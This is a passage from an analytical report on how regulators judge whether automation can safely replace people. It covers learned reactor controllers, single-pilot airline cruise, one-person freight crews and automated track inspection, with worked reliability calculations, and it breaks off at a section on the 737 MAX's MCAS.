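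### Where a learned controller would fit

Classifying a reactor as operator-independent shows only that it is safe if nobody acts. Such a reactor may seem ideal for a learned controller, because public safety does not depend on anybody catching the controller's mistakes, but a controller acts all the time. The applicant therefore has to answer the question that the NRC raises about human error, which is whether the worst thing the controller does could raise the dose above 1 rem.

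In the mine reactor, the controller turns drums beside the core to speed up or slow down the chain reaction. The worst it could do with them is turn every drum to full power as fast as the motors allow. Suppose the fuel's coating starts to fail at about 1,600 °C. If engineers calculate that the fuel would reach at most 1,300 °C before the rising temperature brought the power down, the controller cannot cause a large radioactive release by turning the drums. If they calculate 1,800 °C, the company could fit slower motors or a mechanical stop and repeat the calculation.

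This argument has a great advantage over testing the network because it still holds after the network is retrained. As long as the motors and stops stay the same, a new version cannot send a command worse than the worst one already analysed. The company would still want evidence that the controller works well, but mostly to protect its equipment and revenue.

Two features of Part 57 could undermine the argument. The first is that applicants may propose their own definitions of terms such as "safety-related" if their safety analysis justifies them. Because quality assurance requirements apply to safety-related equipment, a company could be tempted to define the term to exclude its controller. The regulator should see the calculation for the worst command before accepting that definition. The second is that questions settled for one reactor stay settled for later reactors of the same design.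 This saves a great deal of repeated work, but a mistake in the first calculation would carry over to every later reactor.

A company could also try to build a record for its controller at a government demonstration reactor and use the test data in its commercial application. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) notes, however, that the agency will still evaluate the safety of each commercial project independently. By the 3/n rule, a year of continuous running without a dangerous command supports only the claim that such commands occur no more than about three times a year. That is useful evidence if the controller's worst command is harmless, but far too weak if a command could cause a radioactive release.

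The NRC's general rules probably do not prevent it from licensing such reactors. In 2024 Southwest Research Institute, an NRC contractor, assessed whether existing regulations and guidance could handle AI and concluded that they mostly could. It sorted the possible gaps into eight categories, including guidance that assumes a person will do something by hand, requirements to keep control rooms habitable when nobody may be in them, periodic testing, software for critical uses, and training. Still, although a rule that requires highly reliable protection applies to a neural network, it does not specify how an applicant should demonstrate that reliability.

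Approval to use a learned controller for a reactor safety function, such as deciding when to shut down, would be a much larger step. Learned protection algorithms fall in region 4 of the three regulators' joint paper, and Part 57 would not authorize one. The nearest American precedent is Purdue University's small research reactor, PUR-1, which changed to fully digital controls and protection in 2019 with the NRC's approval, but its protection system follows rules that engineers wrote. Researchers there have since used machine learning to monitor the reactor and predict its behaviour, but not to control it. A research reactor with a very small core would be a good place to give learned software some control, because its operators could use hardware to limit how much power any command could add.

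Britain and Canada have less to change than the United States to allow small crews, because neither relies on a national staffing table like the American one. A British operator has to satisfy the Office for Nuclear Regulation that it has enough competent people for its site. In Canada, the operator sets each plant's minimum staff complement by analysing the plant's tasks and emergencies, and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission enforces that minimum through the licence. Part 57's staffing plans would bring American practice closer to both.

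British law also requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so staying below a fixed dose would not be enough. If the mine reactor were in Britain, its owner might have to explain why the drums had no cheap mechanical stop, even if the fuel would survive without one.

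## Deciding whether a second pilot or train crew member can go

Designers can make a small reactor safe without operators by choosing its size, fuel and cooling. They cannot do the same for an airliner over the Atlantic, and even a parked freight train needs somebody to secure it. A company that wants to remove one of two crew members therefore has to account for all the work that person does.

### Listing the work

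A job description is a poor starting point, because people also do useful things that nobody assigned to them. The company has to watch real shifts, interview crews and read incident reports. It can then assign each task to a machine, a person elsewhere, the remaining crew member or nobody. For the conductor of an American freight train, part of the list might look like this:

| What the conductor does | Who or what could do it instead | What the railroad might lose |
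|---|---|---|
| Calls out signals and speed limits | Automatic train control | Protection where the equipment is missing or has failed |
| Writes down the dispatcher's instructions while the train moves | A data link to a screen in the cab | A second reader who might notice a mistake |
| Walks back to find the fault when the train stops unexpectedly | A mobile worker in a truck | Time |
| Sets hand brakes on a parked train | The engineer, alone | Someone who might notice that there are too few |
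| Keeps the engineer talking at four in the morning | Nobody | Alertness |

Some of these losses are easy to estimate. If the fault is at the back of a 2.5 km train, a conductor walking at 3 km/h reaches it in 50 minutes. A mobile worker 100 km away needs well over an hour, and the train may be blocking the road to a hospital in the meantime. The loss in the last row is harder to estimate. An alerter can stop the train, but it doesn't keep the engineer interested in the track ahead.

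To provide an equivalent level of safety, the new arrangement must be at least as safe as the old one overall, though not necessarily on every task. Automatic train control may prevent more missed signals than conductors did, and the railroad can count that gain against a loss elsewhere, as long as the total includes the tasks in the rows marked "nobody".

Cross-checking shows how much a partial replacement can leave uncovered. Suppose a pilot makes a wrong entry or choice once in 50 flights and the second pilot catches nine out of ten, so that one in 500 flights continues with an uncorrected error. A computer then replaces the second pilot. It catches 99 per cent of errors in the 60 per cent of tasks it can check, and nobody checks the rest:

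(1/50) × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.01) = about 1 in 123 flights

Four times as many errors get through with the computer as with a second pilot, although the computer is much better than a person at the tasks it covers. It would have to cover about 91 per cent of tasks to match the second pilot.

### One pilot awake in the cruise

EASA commissioned a risk assessment after aircraft manufacturers proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise while the other sleeps. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, start with how two pilots handle 25 situations, from routine radio calls to a hijacking, and work out what changes in each when one of them is resting. The proposed rest period could last up to 150 minutes. European rules already allow a tired pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery.

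Some tasks are easy to give up. A sleeping pilot cannot overhear other aircraft on the radio, for example, but what they say matters little during cruise, and a data link can store it. Other aircraft on a collision course are also manageable if the autopilot can fly the avoiding manoeuvre by itself.

A second pilot's ability to notice that the other is ill is much harder to replace. Zon and Roelen cite a simulator study in which pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect a colleague's subtle incapacitation. If a flight attendant looked into the cockpit every 15 minutes instead, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes. Many cargo flights couldn't use this check because they carry no flight attendant.

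Sudden, complete incapacitation is rare. Zon and Roelen put its probability at around one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65, without stating the period it covers. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a companion report on flying with a single pilot throughout, gives 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours. Partial incapacitation, which includes severe tiredness, seems to be far more common. Pilots who answered the project's survey reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, one rest period in 200 would leave an impaired pilot alone at the controls. The survey rate is rough because it relies on the memories of pilots who chose to respond, and the survey did not define partial incapacitation. Even if the rate is ten times too high, partial incapacitation is still much more common than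 complete incapacitation.

Equipment that detects drowsiness is not yet good enough. Boeing has a system that shows an alert when nobody has touched certain controls for a set time, and Airbus worked on a similar one in the early 2000s. EASA's *Report on pilot incapacitation management* describes a trial of such a monitor with 28 pilots, which found that counting inputs was not enough to judge fatigue reliably. An alert pilot may have no need to touch the controls for long periods in the cruise. Cameras can track eyelids, but sunglasses and changing light interfere with them. A camera system would probably also rely on a trained neural network, and its developer would find it as hard to define every drowsy face as to define every picture of a red signal.

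False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. One false alarm per 100 hours would wake the resting pilot in one rest period out of 40. If the detector caught only complete incapacitation, which occurs once per million hours, it would give 10,000 false alarms for every real one, and crews would soon stop believing it. If it also caught drowsiness, at the rate pilots reported, it would give about five false alarms for every real one.

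The sleeping pilot is also a weaker backup than a pilot who is awake in the next seat. Grogginess after waking, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. Some emergencies allow far less time. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeping pilot has to wake up, understand what has happened and put on a mask in that time.

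The most mundane obstacle in the study is that the flying pilot will need the toilet. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits on average, which is less than the proposed rest period. If the resting pilot needs 35 minutes to recover after waking, the flying pilot has to wake him about 85 minutes after her own last visit. On every long flight, the second pilot allows the other to leave the cockpit safely, though two-pilot procedures have no reason to list this as a safety task.

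### Two simulator experiments

For *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) also tested the idea on five professional crews. The crews arrived at an Airbus A320 simulator at three in the morning, after less than four hours' sleep on average. One pilot then slept in the cockpit while the other flew. Two crews completed the full rest period. For the other three, the researchers cut it short with news that the destination airport had closed, and simulated an engine fire three minutes later.

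The interrupted crews handled the fire almost as quickly as the others, pressing the fire button after an average of 1.0 minutes, compared with 0.9. But one of the three resting pilots did not consider himself fit to act, so his captain did both jobs. The flying pilots' condition was in some ways more worrying, since four out of five reported high fatigue and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The experiment banned coffee and food, which probably made the fatigue worse. It also had no comparison flight with two pilots awake, so it cannot show how much of the fatigue came from being alone.

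The debriefings revealed effects that wouldn't appear on a list of official tasks. Pilots avoided moving around or calling the cabin because they didn't want to wake their colleague. After the airport closed, one pilot worked more slowly to give the other time to wake up properly.

A second experiment, reported in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), tested decisions and workload in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. Nine crews dealt with a sick passenger on one flight and a double hydraulic failure on another. The resting pilot waited outside the simulator and came back about two minutes after the flying pilot called. During the hydraulic failure, three of the nine flying pilots rated their mental workload between 8 and 10 out of 10, while another gave ratings close to zero. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed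 only because an alarm sounded. On the medical flight, a pilot chose a diversion airport that was closed and discovered the mistake while explaining the decision to the returning colleague.

Three crews also left reverse thrust out of their landing calculation, concluded that they needed more than 3,400 metres of runway, and flew on for about an extra hour despite a warning to land as soon as possible. This is not strong evidence against flying alone, because the researchers could not tell whether the crews had left out reverse thrust on purpose, and no two-pilot crew flew the same failure for comparison.

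The clearest result was that most returning pilots did not fully follow the procedure, which barred them from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes to allow for sleep inertia. Five of the nine did not fully comply on the medical flight, and six did not after the hydraulic failure. They were captains who had been drinking coffee rather than sleeping, so they had less reason to wait. Still, a safety case should not depend on a captain sitting and watching a first officer handle an emergency. Nearly all the crews also mentioned that a first officer may hesitate to wake the captain for something that could turn out to be trivial.

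Neither experiment could have shown that the idea was safe. Even if all nine A350 crews had performed perfectly, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 28 per cent, because at that rate nine crews in a row would succeed about 5 per cent of the time (0.72^9 ≈ 0.05). Niedermeier and Buch present their trials as a way of finding hazards, which the trials did well, and make no claim about probabilities.

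### What EASA concluded, and how others responded

EASA reported in June 2025 that nobody could demonstrate an equivalent level of safety in present cockpits, and named five obstacles: detecting incapacitation, fatigue, sleep inertia, cross-checking and physiological needs. This is a weaker finding than "one pilot is unsafe". Zon and Roelen repeatedly note that manufacturers had not described the systems they were planning, so the researchers could not judge whether those systems would work.

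Airbus said in a 2022 presentation, cited by Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, that its aims included managing drowsiness, reducing workload, making the aircraft more resilient and allowing a safe lavatory break. A manufacturer may have good commercial reasons to keep the details private, but a regulator cannot give it credit for equipment that nobody has been allowed to examine.

Pilots' unions were more satisfied with the outcome. According to FLYER, the European Cockpit Association took the study to mean that single-pilot airliners had stalled for now. The result was not very surprising, because EASA had already called for cockpit changes in its January 2025 safety plan, as Gilbert notes in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*.

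The dispute also affected the research. Airbus, Dassault, Embraer and the main pilots' associations all joined the project's consultation group, but Ferraiuolo (2025) reports in *Final report on stakeholder engagement* that EASA kept the project out of public conferences because the subject was so sensitive. Fischer and colleagues recruited only five crews in ten months, half the number they wanted, and list that sensitivity among the likely reasons.

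EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "Smart Cockpit", with systems that reduce workload, monitor the crew's alertness and protect against security threats, and to prove its benefits with two pilots on board. Starting with two pilots is sensible because the second can record what the equipment misses. To show that its monitor detects at least 90 per cent of drowsy pilots, a manufacturer would need 29 detections in a row, by the same calculation as for the tank's trip. At two cases of drowsiness per 1,000 flight hours, this would take about 14,500 hours, which 50 long-haul aircraft could fly in about three weeks. The same evidence for complete incapacitation, at one case per million hours, would take 29 million hours. An airline could therefore test the monitor on drowsiness quite quickly, but would have to rely on simulation and analysis for complete incapacitation.

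The business case may change before the technology is ready. Zon and Roelen expected no economic benefit unless regulators also let two-pilot crews fly longer hours, and found no sign that regulators would do so.

### Ironies of automation

Flying with a single pilot from take-off to landing requires much more of the aircraft. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck explain that, near the ground, a monitor has to detect almost instantly that the pilot is incapacitated, and the aircraft then has to complete the take-off or land by itself. An airliner that can do this can fly without a pilot in normal conditions. The pilot would mostly watch, and would make decisions when something unforeseen happened.

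The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the trouble with such jobs in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. Automation also removes the routine work that kept up people's skills. People must also watch for rare faults, but when almost nothing happens on a display, even a motivated person cannot watch it closely for more than about half an hour, a fifth of the proposed rest period on a long flight.

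Better automation makes the lack of practice worse. Suppose a pilot makes 100 flights a year and has to take over from the autopilot in difficult conditions once in 200 flights, or every two years. If engineers make these takeovers ten times rarer, she will face one every 20 years. She may have only one or two in her career, and they will be in situations that a very good autopilot could not handle.

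A better autopilot can still reduce accidents even if the pilot becomes worse at handling its failures. If she used to mishandle one failure in 100 and now mishandles one in 20, accidents from this cause still fall by half, because the failures are ten times rarer. But Bainbridge's argument means that we can't assume her performance will stay the same. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, so some of the salary saved on the second pilot may have to be spent on simulator time for the first.

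A smaller crew also reduces on-the-job training. Pilots in both roles told Fischer and colleagues that spending long periods alone would give them fewer chances to learn from more experienced pilots. Railroads have a similar problem, since many American engineers started as conductors.

The usual alternatives, which put a pilot on the ground, don't remove the difficulty. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck note that a ground pilot who assists one flight throughout saves nothing. One who watches several flights may be just as bored until there is an emergency, and also depends on a data link that could fail or be attacked.

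Small business jets such as the Pilatus PC-24 already fly with one pilot, but regulators accept this partly because few people are on board. Single-pilot flights also have a poor record when the pilot is incapacitated. FAA guidance cited in the same report lists 32 such cases on American charter flights in the 1980s, all with a single pilot, and 32 deaths. Over the same period, airline crews had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the figures come from accident data, which could leave out charter pilots who felt ill and landed without harm. But the airline record is still good evidence that a second pilot protects against incapacitation.

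### The American crew-size rule

American freight railroads have argued with their regulator about the second crew member for a decade. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person minimum in 2016, though it admitted having no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were safer or less safe than two-person crews. In May 2019, under a new administration, it withdrew the proposal, concluded that no crew-size rule was necessary, and declared that its decision overrode state crew-size laws. A federal appeals court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, partly because the agency had not given adequate notice or reasons.

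The agency proposed a two-person rule again in 2022 and issued it in April 2024. Small railroads may continue some existing one-person operations if they meet certain conditions, and a railroad that wants to start a new one can petition for special approval. The petition must include a risk assessment, and if it is approved, the railroad must report on the operation's safety every year. The petition process therefore makes the task-by-task method a legal requirement, provided that the agency insists on a complete list of tasks.

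The large railroads' trade association has asked the government to scrap the rule, and the agency it has to persuade generally favors deregulation. Progressive Railroading's *Deregulation, streamlining NEPA, grant reform among FRA's priorities, deputy administrator says* (2025) reports the deputy administrator as saying that the agency had to remove ten regulations for each new one and wanted to do so "without compromising safety". However, the appeals court that upheld the rule in August 2026 found that the agency had reasonably justified its safety rationale, and rejected the industry's claim of government overreach, Law360 reports. The court was judging the agency's reasoning, so its decision does not establish that two people are safer than one. The agency could still repeal the rule, but it would have to explain why it had changed its position, and a court could reject a weak explanation,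 as the 2021 decision shows.

The accident statistics hardly changed between 2019 and 2024, but the agency shifted the burden of proof to the railroads. In 2019 it took the lack of evidence against one-person crews as a reason not to regulate. In 2024 it required each railroad to show that its own plan was safe, because evidence that such crews were safe was also lacking. The 2024 approach is better for a change that could kill members of the public, because the railroad knows its own routes and trains and will keep the money it saves.

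### Why accident records settle so little

Both sides' evidence is weaker than it looks. The railroads cite Europe, where most freight trains have one driver, but European freight trains are usually much shorter and run on denser networks, where help is closer. American one-person crews have worked mainly on small railroads, often at low speeds. A good safety record under those conditions is weak evidence about how safe one-person crews would be on a 2.5 km train in the Rocky Mountains. Unions can list accidents in which a conductor helped, but they cannot count the accidents that conductors prevented, because nobody files a report when a conductor points out a red signal and the engineer brakes.

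There are also few accidents to compare. Suppose serious accidents happen once in 50 million train-miles with two people on board. By the 3/n rule, one-person trains would have to run 150 million miles without a serious accident to support a claim that they are as safe. Detecting a modest increase in risk takes even longer. If railroads expected 25 serious accidents over some period and had 30, the risk might have risen by 20 per cent, but chance alone would produce 30 or more nearly one time in five.

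Individual accidents do not settle the question either. In December 2013 an oil train hit a derailed grain train near Casselton, North Dakota, and caught fire. Railroad workers, including crew members, pulled undamaged tank cars away from the flames. In 2016 the agency cited this as an example of what crews can do. When it withdrew the proposal in 2019, it argued that a smaller crew with a well-planned emergency response might have done the same.

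A second person can also fail to help. EASA's incapacitation report mentions the 2003 derailment at Waterfall in Australia, where a foot pedal meant to stop the train if the driver collapsed failed to do so. The train also had a guard, who could have applied the emergency brake but didn't. When a railroad asks to remove a crew member, the regulator should not hold it to the standard of a crew member who notices everything, or assume that a dead man's pedal will detect every collapse.

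### Lac-Mégantic

The worst accident in this debate happened on 6 July 2013 in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The Montreal, Maine and Atlantic Railway had begun running one-person trains in Canada the year before. Some officials in the government's Quebec office had doubts about the company, but it did not need outside approval as long as it followed the existing operating rules.

The engineer parked a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope above the town for the night. He set seven hand brakes and tested them, but he left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test, so it didn't show whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train. Canada's Transportation Safety Board later calculated that the train needed at least 17 hand brakes, and possibly as many as 26. After he left, the lead locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its engine. With no engine running to supply them,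 the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and shortly before one in the morning the train began to roll. It reached about 105 km/h and derailed in the centre of town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

Investigators identified 18 causes and contributing factors, including poor maintenance, weak training and ineffective government oversight. They examined the one-person crew closely but could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the accident. This leaves the question open, though people sometimes quote it as if it cleared one-person crews. A second crew member could have set more brakes in the same time or spotted the mistake in the test, but someone with the same poor training might also have agreed that seven brakes were enough.

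The investigation was much clearer about the company's preparation. The company's risk assessment had not covered what would happen when one person did jobs that two had shared, such as securing a train and leaving it unattended at the end of a shift. A task-by-task list would have included that job, and the company could then have looked for a way to replace the second person's check. Mechanical options included wiring the lead locomotive's safety controls to apply the train's brakes when the engine lost power, and installing a derail, a device that forces a runaway train off the track, which could have stopped the train before it reached the town.

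Within three weeks of the accident, while the investigation was still under way, the Canadian government ordered railways to put at least two people on any train hauling tank cars of dangerous goods.

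## Replacing scheduled inspections with automated monitoring

Safety rules also make companies pay people to look for faults that could cause accidents. American railroads must send an inspector along their busier lines twice a week, on foot or in a slow vehicle. Since 2018 they have been asking to inspect less often, because machines can now measure the track.

### Deciding when to look

The heated tank's trip depends on a shut-off valve. Under fixed-interval maintenance, a mechanic takes the valve apart every, say, two years, whatever its condition. An inspector can easily check that the company did the work, but the mechanic will usually find a healthy valve and may damage it while reassembling it. Under condition-based maintenance, a sensor times each closure, and the mechanic comes only when the valve takes more than, say, three seconds to close. A company can also train a program on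 the records of many valves to predict when this one will fail.

Neither of the newer methods can detect a problem that the sensors don't measure. A mechanic would probably notice a corroding bolt, but the corrosion doesn't slow the valve down, so a sensor that measures the valve's speed won't detect it. Prediction also requires examples of failure, and a well-maintained plant has few because its mechanics replace parts before they fail.

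How often somebody needs to look depends on how quickly a fault develops. Suppose a fault is visible for D weeks before it becomes dangerous, inspectors pass k times a week, and each pass has the same independent chance p of finding it:

chance that every inspection misses it = (1 − p)^(kD)

If a crack is visible for two weeks and an inspector has a 50 per cent chance of noticing it at each inspection, inspectors miss 6 per cent of such cracks when they inspect twice a week and 25 per cent when they inspect once a week. If a fault takes six months to develop, they find nearly all such faults on either schedule.

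### What the machines found

The machines measure track geometry, which the Federal Railroad Administration's *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024) defines mainly as the distance between the rails (the gauge) and the rails' straightness, levelness and difference in height. Some ride unattended on ordinary trains. They compare measurements with fixed limits, so the dispute does not concern unexplainable software. Railroads also use machine learning to recognise damaged components in pictures, which could eventually cover some of what geometry measurement misses.

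The railroads' trade association bases its case on test programmes that began in 2018. *TGMS Waiver Petition* (Gordon, 2025) reports that geometry defects on the test routes fell from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles. The association's own research subsidiary did the analysis (Reason Foundation, *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety*). Norfolk Southern (2025) reports a fall from 0.11 to 0.04 and then 0.02 per 100 miles over three phases, the last of which required only two visual inspections a month.

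The improvement is probably real, but frequent measurement and prompt repair can explain it even if reducing visual inspections contributed nothing. Railroads can measure track geometry as often as they like without a waiver. The effect of reducing visual inspections should therefore be judged by comparing track that has automated measurement and all its visual inspections with track that has automated measurement and fewer visual inspections. The test programmes were a poor source for that comparison because several railroads never went below the required number of visual inspections, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (2025).

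Simple counts of defects are even less helpful. Smith (2023) recounts in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration* that the FRA found machines identified 200 defects for every one that people saw in BNSF Railway's first test. The track workers' union, BMWED, counted 7,142 defects found by people and 719 found by machines in BNSF's later filings, a ratio of ten to one in the other direction. Only 156 of the defects people found concerned track geometry, so the counts for people and machines largely cover different kinds of defects.

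The Federal Railroad Administration's *Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems* (2017) is better evidence because researchers verified the condition of the track on the ground, though it had only four participants per method on each of two railroads. The field study found no overall difference between people and machines. Both missed many problems, but people were better at spotting track that needed maintenance of any kind, while machines were better at spotting dangerous geometry.

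### One dangerous defect left unwatched

The union wants more machine inspections, but in addition to the human ones. It says machines can detect only 26 per cent of track defects. In that figure, an overgrown ditch counts as much as a broken rail joint, so it doesn't measure how dangerous the missed defects are. But both sides agree that machines miss some things. The Association of American Railroads (2025) says people are best at evaluating vegetation, turnouts and frogs (the castings where one rail crosses another). The FRA has said the machines cannot directly check drainage, vegetation, crossties, joint bars, switches and crossings.

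An illustrative stretch of track shows how this gap can matter even when the machines improve the total. Each year it develops 100 cases of widening gauge, 100 rotten crossties and 40 cracked joint bars, the plates that bolt rail ends together. Widening gauge becomes dangerous in eight weeks. An inspector notices it 5 per cent of the time, while a monthly machine run catches 95 per cent of cases. Rotten crossties become dangerous in 26 weeks and cracked joint bars in two. An inspector notices a rotten crosstie 20 per cent of the time and a cracked joint bar half the time, but the machine detects neither.

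| Defects missed each year | Two visual inspections a week | Two a week plus machine | One a week plus machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widening gauge (100) | 44 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Rotten crossties (100) | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cracked joint bars (40) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| All defects (240) | 46.5 | 4.7 | 13.6 |

Replacing one of the two weekly inspections with the machine cuts missed defects by 70 per cent, a figure the railroad could truthfully advertise, but it also quadruples missed joint bars. If one missed joint bar in five causes a derailment, but only one missed gauge problem in 50 does, derailments rise from about 1.4 to 2.1 a year. Adding the machine and keeping both inspections would cut them to about 0.5.

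The result depends on the assumptions. If fewer than about one in nine missed joint bars caused a derailment, the new arrangement would be safer than the old one, though still less safe than keeping both inspections. Gordon argues that the conditions machines miss develop slowly, which would make them like the crossties in the table. But the union's examples include washouts and obstructions, which can appear overnight. Railroads already have to make special inspections after floods and storms, but an unexpected obstruction could go unseen for longer under the new arrangement.

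The railroads also say they would send inspectors where the data indicate problems, which could work. If inspectors now notice half of cracked joint bars on each inspection, and would notice three-quarters with less routine track to cover, one inspection a week would miss no more of them than two did before. A railroad that dismissed the inspectors would lose this benefit.

### Eight years of waivers and lawsuits

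The union lost an early challenge when the D.C. Circuit (2019), a federal appeals court, let BNSF's test go ahead. In January 2021 the FRA allowed BNSF to use the same approach between Chicago and Los Angeles. In 2022 it refused to add more routes, saying an advisory committee was still studying the subject.

A different appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, threw out that refusal in 2023 because the agency had barely explained it. The FRA refused again, arguing among other things that BNSF had not shown that a wider waiver would improve safety. In June 2024 the court ordered the agency to expand the waiver. In *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, Smith (2024) wrote that the law requires only that a waiver be "consistent with railroad safety". The FRA had also written in 2021 that meeting certain conditions "will allow BNSF to expand", and the court treated this as a promise.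 Judge Graves agreed that the agency had explained itself badly, but objected that ordering a waiver showed too little regard for its safety expertise.

A regulator that wants to judge a trial's results before allowing the next step has to say so in the trial's original terms, because a court may hold it to any looser wording.

The advisory committee gave up without a consensus in 2024. That October the FRA proposed making geometry measurement compulsory, and wrote that it "is not a substitute for visual track inspections". In December 2025 the agency nevertheless granted an industry-wide waiver, on stricter terms than the railroads had requested:

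| | Railroads' request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Two a month | One a week |
| Machine inspections | One a month | One a month |
| Geometry defects allowed per 100 miles | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Serious geometry defects allowed per 100 miles | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Time to act on a defect | 72 hours, or 48 if serious | 24 hours, or at once if serious |
| Return to the old inspection schedule | After two months above a limit | The next week |

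The time limits are looser than they look because they start only when a qualified employee has validated the data, which the railroad must do "promptly". The 2024 proposal would have given railroads one hour from the moment the machine passed over the defect.

Union Pacific began using the waiver in March 2026, BNSF in April, CSX in July and Norfolk Southern in August. BMWED says the waiver was due to cover nearly a third of the large railroads' track by July. The union supports a bill in Congress, the Secure Tracks Act, that would write two inspections a week into law.

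Four trains derailed near Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026, two of them after Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect there. But the railroad told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the area (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026). If so, the number of derailments there is not evidence for or against the waiver.

### When the evidence stops

Cutting inspections also removes some of the evidence about whether the cut was safe. In the example, inspectors used to find 37.5 of the 40 joint bars that crack each year, but with one inspection a week they find 30. The railroad's records would show a 20 per cent fall in cracked joint bars, as if the track had improved, even though just as many bars crack and four times as many go unnoticed.

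While people and machines inspect the same track, comparing their results can show what each misses. Suppose inspectors find 50 gauge defects, the machine finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The inspectors found half of the machine's 80, so their 50 are probably about half of all the defects. That suggests a total of about 100, including ten that both missed. If the visual inspections stop, the company can no longer estimate how many defects the machine misses. Even with both lists, the estimate is too low if some defects are hard for both the inspectors and the machine to find.

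The loss is worse for a program that learns from inspection records. If it wrongly predicts that a section of track is healthy and nobody inspects the track, the program never receives the example that would have corrected it. Retraining on the new records can make it more confident in the same mistake.

### Sensors and turbines at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have a similar reason to cut scheduled work. Technicians traditionally check the calibration of pressure transmitters during every refuelling shutdown and usually find that no adjustment is needed. While the reactor runs, online monitoring instead compares readings from several transmitters that measure the same pressure. The NRC accepted the general idea in 2000, and in 2021 it approved a specific method for extending calibration intervals.

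If four transmitters read 155 bar and one drifts to 156, the software can detect the difference, but if all four drift up by one bar, their readings still match and it detects nothing. A plant can guard against this by calibrating a different transmitter by hand at each refuelling. With refuelling every two years, each transmitter gets a manual check every eight years instead of every two, and the plant always has one recently checked instrument to compare with the rest.

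Agreement between the transmitters at 155 bar also doesn't show that they would be accurate at 130 bar, where they might have to trigger a shutdown. The monitoring therefore has to include data from start-ups and shutdowns, when the pressure passes through the whole range.

Software that decides which maintenance to skip can create safety problems even on equipment that seems to have little to do with safety. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of an AI system that analyses a turbine's maintenance data and recommends dropping some tasks. As a result, the turbine has more needless trips. Each trip can shut down the reactor, so the reactor's safety systems have to act more often than they should.

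The records could easily lead such a program to drop useful tasks. If technicians have changed an oil filter 100 times and never found a damaged bearing, the program may classify the task as useless, even though the clean oil protected the bearing. Suppose dropping this and similar tasks saves $300,000 a year but adds one turbine trip every two years, each of which stops a 1,000 MW reactor for two days. At the $960,000 of lost sales a day calculated earlier, the plant loses an average of $960,000 in sales a year. Staff may not discover the increase in trips for several years, and by then they may blame the turbine's age.

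### What a regulator can require

A regulator can require an overlap period in which the machines run while people continue every scheduled inspection. For track, the overlap should last at least a year, because heat, frost and heavy rain cause different defects. The company should report the results separately for each type of defect, along with the raw measurements. BMWED complains that when Union Pacific and BNSF joined the waiver, they supplied mostly summaries, which outsiders cannot check.

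After the overlap, the regulator could reduce inspections on half of the eligible lines, chosen at random, and compare them with the other half. The FRA lets railroads choose which lines to include, so they can start with their best track, though it requires them to keep the same lines for a year. The agency plans to consider further cuts after the waiver's first year, but even Union Pacific will not have a full year of results until the end of March 2027.

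People also have to keep looking for defects that the machines cannot detect. The FRA reserves the right to run its own measuring vehicles over the same track, and in 2025 it had ten, including seven geometry cars (Federal Railroad Administration, 2026). These can expose a badly calibrated machine, but to check for cracked joint bars the regulator has to send people to randomly chosen places soon after a routine inspection. To support a claim that routine inspections catch at least 90 per cent of cracked bars, these people would have to find 29 cracked bars in a row that the railroad had already recorded. If one bar in 1,000 is cracked, they would have to examine about 29,000 bars, which is a lot of work but much less than inspecting the whole network again.

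The conditions for restoring the old schedule should cover the same defects. The FRA's automatic trigger counts only geometry defects, so a railroad could miss every cracked joint bar without setting it off. The agency can pause the waiver if trains derail or if its inspectors' reports differ greatly from the railroad's, but neither event pauses it automatically.

Averages can also hide a bad stretch of track. A 1,000-mile group may have 20 geometry defects and still meet the limit of 2.0 per 100 miles, even if 15 of them are within the same 50 miles. Railroads propose their own groups, and BMWED says BNSF divided nearly 24,000 miles into two broad reporting territories. A regulator could apply the limit to each short section as well as to the group.

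Finally, the company needs enough people to return to the old schedule. A railroad that exceeds the FRA's limits has to resume two visual inspections a week, starting the following week. If it has dismissed half its inspectors, it won't be able to comply, and the regulator will have to choose between accepting fewer inspections and slowing or stopping the trains. The approval should require the company to keep those inspectors, or a contract for replacements who already know the track, until the trial ends.

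## Keeping the decision independent of commercial and political pressure

A condition that makes a railroad bring back inspectors or slow its trains protects the public only if the regulator enforces it when the railroad objects. Companies and politicians can also influence a decision much earlier, by affecting what reviewers see, how long they have, and what happens to them if they refuse approval. For Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, the pressure came from a sales promise and affected what the FAA knew about software called MCAS.

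### What MCAS did

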